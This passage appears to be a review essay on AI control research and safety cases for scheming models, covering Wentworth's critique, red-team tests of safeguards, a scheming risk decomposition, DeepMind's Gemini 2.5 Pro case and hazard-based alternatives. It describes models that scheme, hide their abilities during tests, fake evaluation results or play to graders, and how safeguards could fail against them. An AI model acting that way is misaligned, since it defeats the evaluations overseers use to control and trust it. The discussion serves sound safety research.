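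In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one reader put numbers on Wentworth's argument and reached the opposite conclusion, that early models and superintelligence both deserve billions of dollars of research. The reader assumed a 10 percent chance that early models cause a catastrophe and a 99 percent chance that superintelligence does so later. The reader also assumed that each billion dollars spent on either problem multiplies the odds of surviving it by about 2.7. But the first billion spent on early models raises the overall chance of survival only from 0.90 to 0.96 percent, while the same money spent on superintelligence raises it to 2.4 percent. On those figures, both are worth funding, and Wentworth is still right that superintelligence should come first. Another reader replied that even if slop matters five or ten times as much as scheming, people may have to solve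 both.

Wentworth seems right that safeguards against a schemer don't protect anyone from slop, though how to divide research money is a separate question. When a reader suggested testing models on problems with checkable answers, Wentworth replied that he expects genuine breakthroughs on those problems and slop on the rest. Where graders can't verify an answer, training favours whatever they find convincing. The results of Højmark and colleagues make that more plausible, since they suggest that training can make a model more attentive to what its grader wants.

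A review strict enough to catch deliberate sabotage should also catch many honest mistakes. But testing such a review requires planting errors in the research, and people can only plant errors they understand. If a whole field shares a misconception, nobody will plant it, and reviewers may well approve research in which a model repeats it.

### A ceiling on ability

Developers who plan for a hostile model still have to say what it can't do. Balesni and colleagues therefore treat the claim that safeguards will hold as a form of inability argument. They propose testing it with two teams and a judge. The blue team explains why the safeguards should hold, the red team tries to show how they could fail, and the judge decides whether each objection is fair and serious. This continues until the red team has no more objections that the judge accepts.

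This is good evidence only if the red team is better at defeating safeguards than the model would be. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that, but they give several reasons why it may be true for now. One is that a red team can learn from its failures, whereas a model that tried and failed would probably be caught. Another is that the developer can give the red team information and tools that the model lacks. But a red team whose members profit from a quick release has a reason not to look very hard.

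Developers who assume that the model is scheming don't need a safety margin for its intentions, but they still need one for its abilities, and a schemer might have distorted their estimate of those too. Suppose the red team can do tasks that would take a typical expert 40 hours, and the developers estimate that the model can do 10-hour tasks. If task length is a fair measure of the relevant skill, they have a safety factor of 4. That factor disappears if the tests showed only half of the model's ability and its ability then doubles while it is in use.

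It is probably still better to rely on judgments about a model's abilities than on judgments about its intentions. Developers can compare a model's abilities with those of earlier models and with what outsiders later get it to do, but they have no comparable record for hidden intentions.

Once a model is more capable than the red team, a successful test shows only that the safeguards stop opponents weaker than the model. The developers could ask the model to attack the safeguards, but a scheming model would have a reason to hold back. Weaker models that the developers trust could help the red team, though perhaps not enough to match the model.

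Supporters of the approach accept this limit. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one of them quoted an earlier essay on controlling powerful AI, which argued that safeguards that treat the model as a black box work only if the most capable model is not too far ahead of the people and weaker models that developers trust. For vastly more capable models, the essay said, safety would have to rest on alignment or on some method that looks inside the model.

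Some limits depend less on the model's skill. Even a very capable model would struggle to guess a 128-bit key, and it can't misuse a machine it isn't connected to in any way. Developers can rely more on limits like these as models improve, but a model with less access is also less useful. If no set of limits is both convincing and practical, the remaining option is not to use the model.

### Scheming in safety cases

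Balesni and colleagues wrote an early account of how a developer could turn this reasoning into a safety case. They divide the risk into three parts:

chance of catastrophe from scheming = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it will if it can × chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

If the three parts are 50, 10 and 2 percent, their product is 0.1 percent. A developer who assumes that the model is scheming replaces the first two figures with 100 percent, which raises the product to 2 percent. Getting back to 0.1 percent requires safeguards that fail a twentieth as often. But the developer no longer has to defend the figures of 50 and 10 percent, which would be hard.

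In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought a safety case could rest on any of three claims: that the model is unable to scheme, that it is unable to cause a catastrophe even if nobody tries to stop it, or that safeguards would prevent it from causing one. They thought evidence that the model had good intentions could support such a case but would not be enough on its own, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong argument from alignment.

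DeepMind based its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the claim that the model lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that harmful scheming would require. Balesni and colleagues had pointed out that such cases risk circular reasoning. Developers can't argue that a model is too limited to fake its results on a test that is supposed to measure the abilities it would need to fake them.

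The external reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case had informed a decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing evidence may exist in private. They praised the company for publishing enough of its case for them to criticise.

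Barrett and Bloomfield later worked with a partly different team on a trial case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), considers what would happen if the agent schemed. Three of the problems it raises concern timing. Staff need time to respond after they detect trouble, the agent's abilities may grow during the period the case covers, and switching off the agent would not remove its code from robots the company has already sold.

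RobotCorp would also need evidence about the underlying model from its developer. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers don't currently give customers safety cases that could provide this evidence. A customer can assume that the model is scheming, but may have little basis for estimating how well it could scheme.

### Listing the hazards first

Some safety engineers object to the way AI researchers build these cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that engineers in established fields first describe the system and identify its hazards, then manage them from design to retirement. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and gather evidence that it is safe to release. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, with testing as only one step.

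Their own example of a safety case includes two hazardous events, deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each has its own controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, so the case treats scheming as one of two hazards instead of starting from the assumption that the model is scheming.

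The complaint is partly fair. Balesni and colleagues list seven threats, from cheating on evaluations to sabotaging military systems, but all seven are things a schemer might do. A developer who starts with these threats could easily overlook a mistake like CrowdStrike's faulty update. The external reviewers found similar gaps in DeepMind's risk categories, which did not cover a person misusing a scheming model. A list of hazards would help developers see which ones their safeguards against a schemer also cover. But a red team playing a hostile model can try things that are not on the list.

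Treating scheming as an ordinary hazard also brings back the problem of measuring it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests of behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues note that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The rate in real use could therefore be well above 1 percent.
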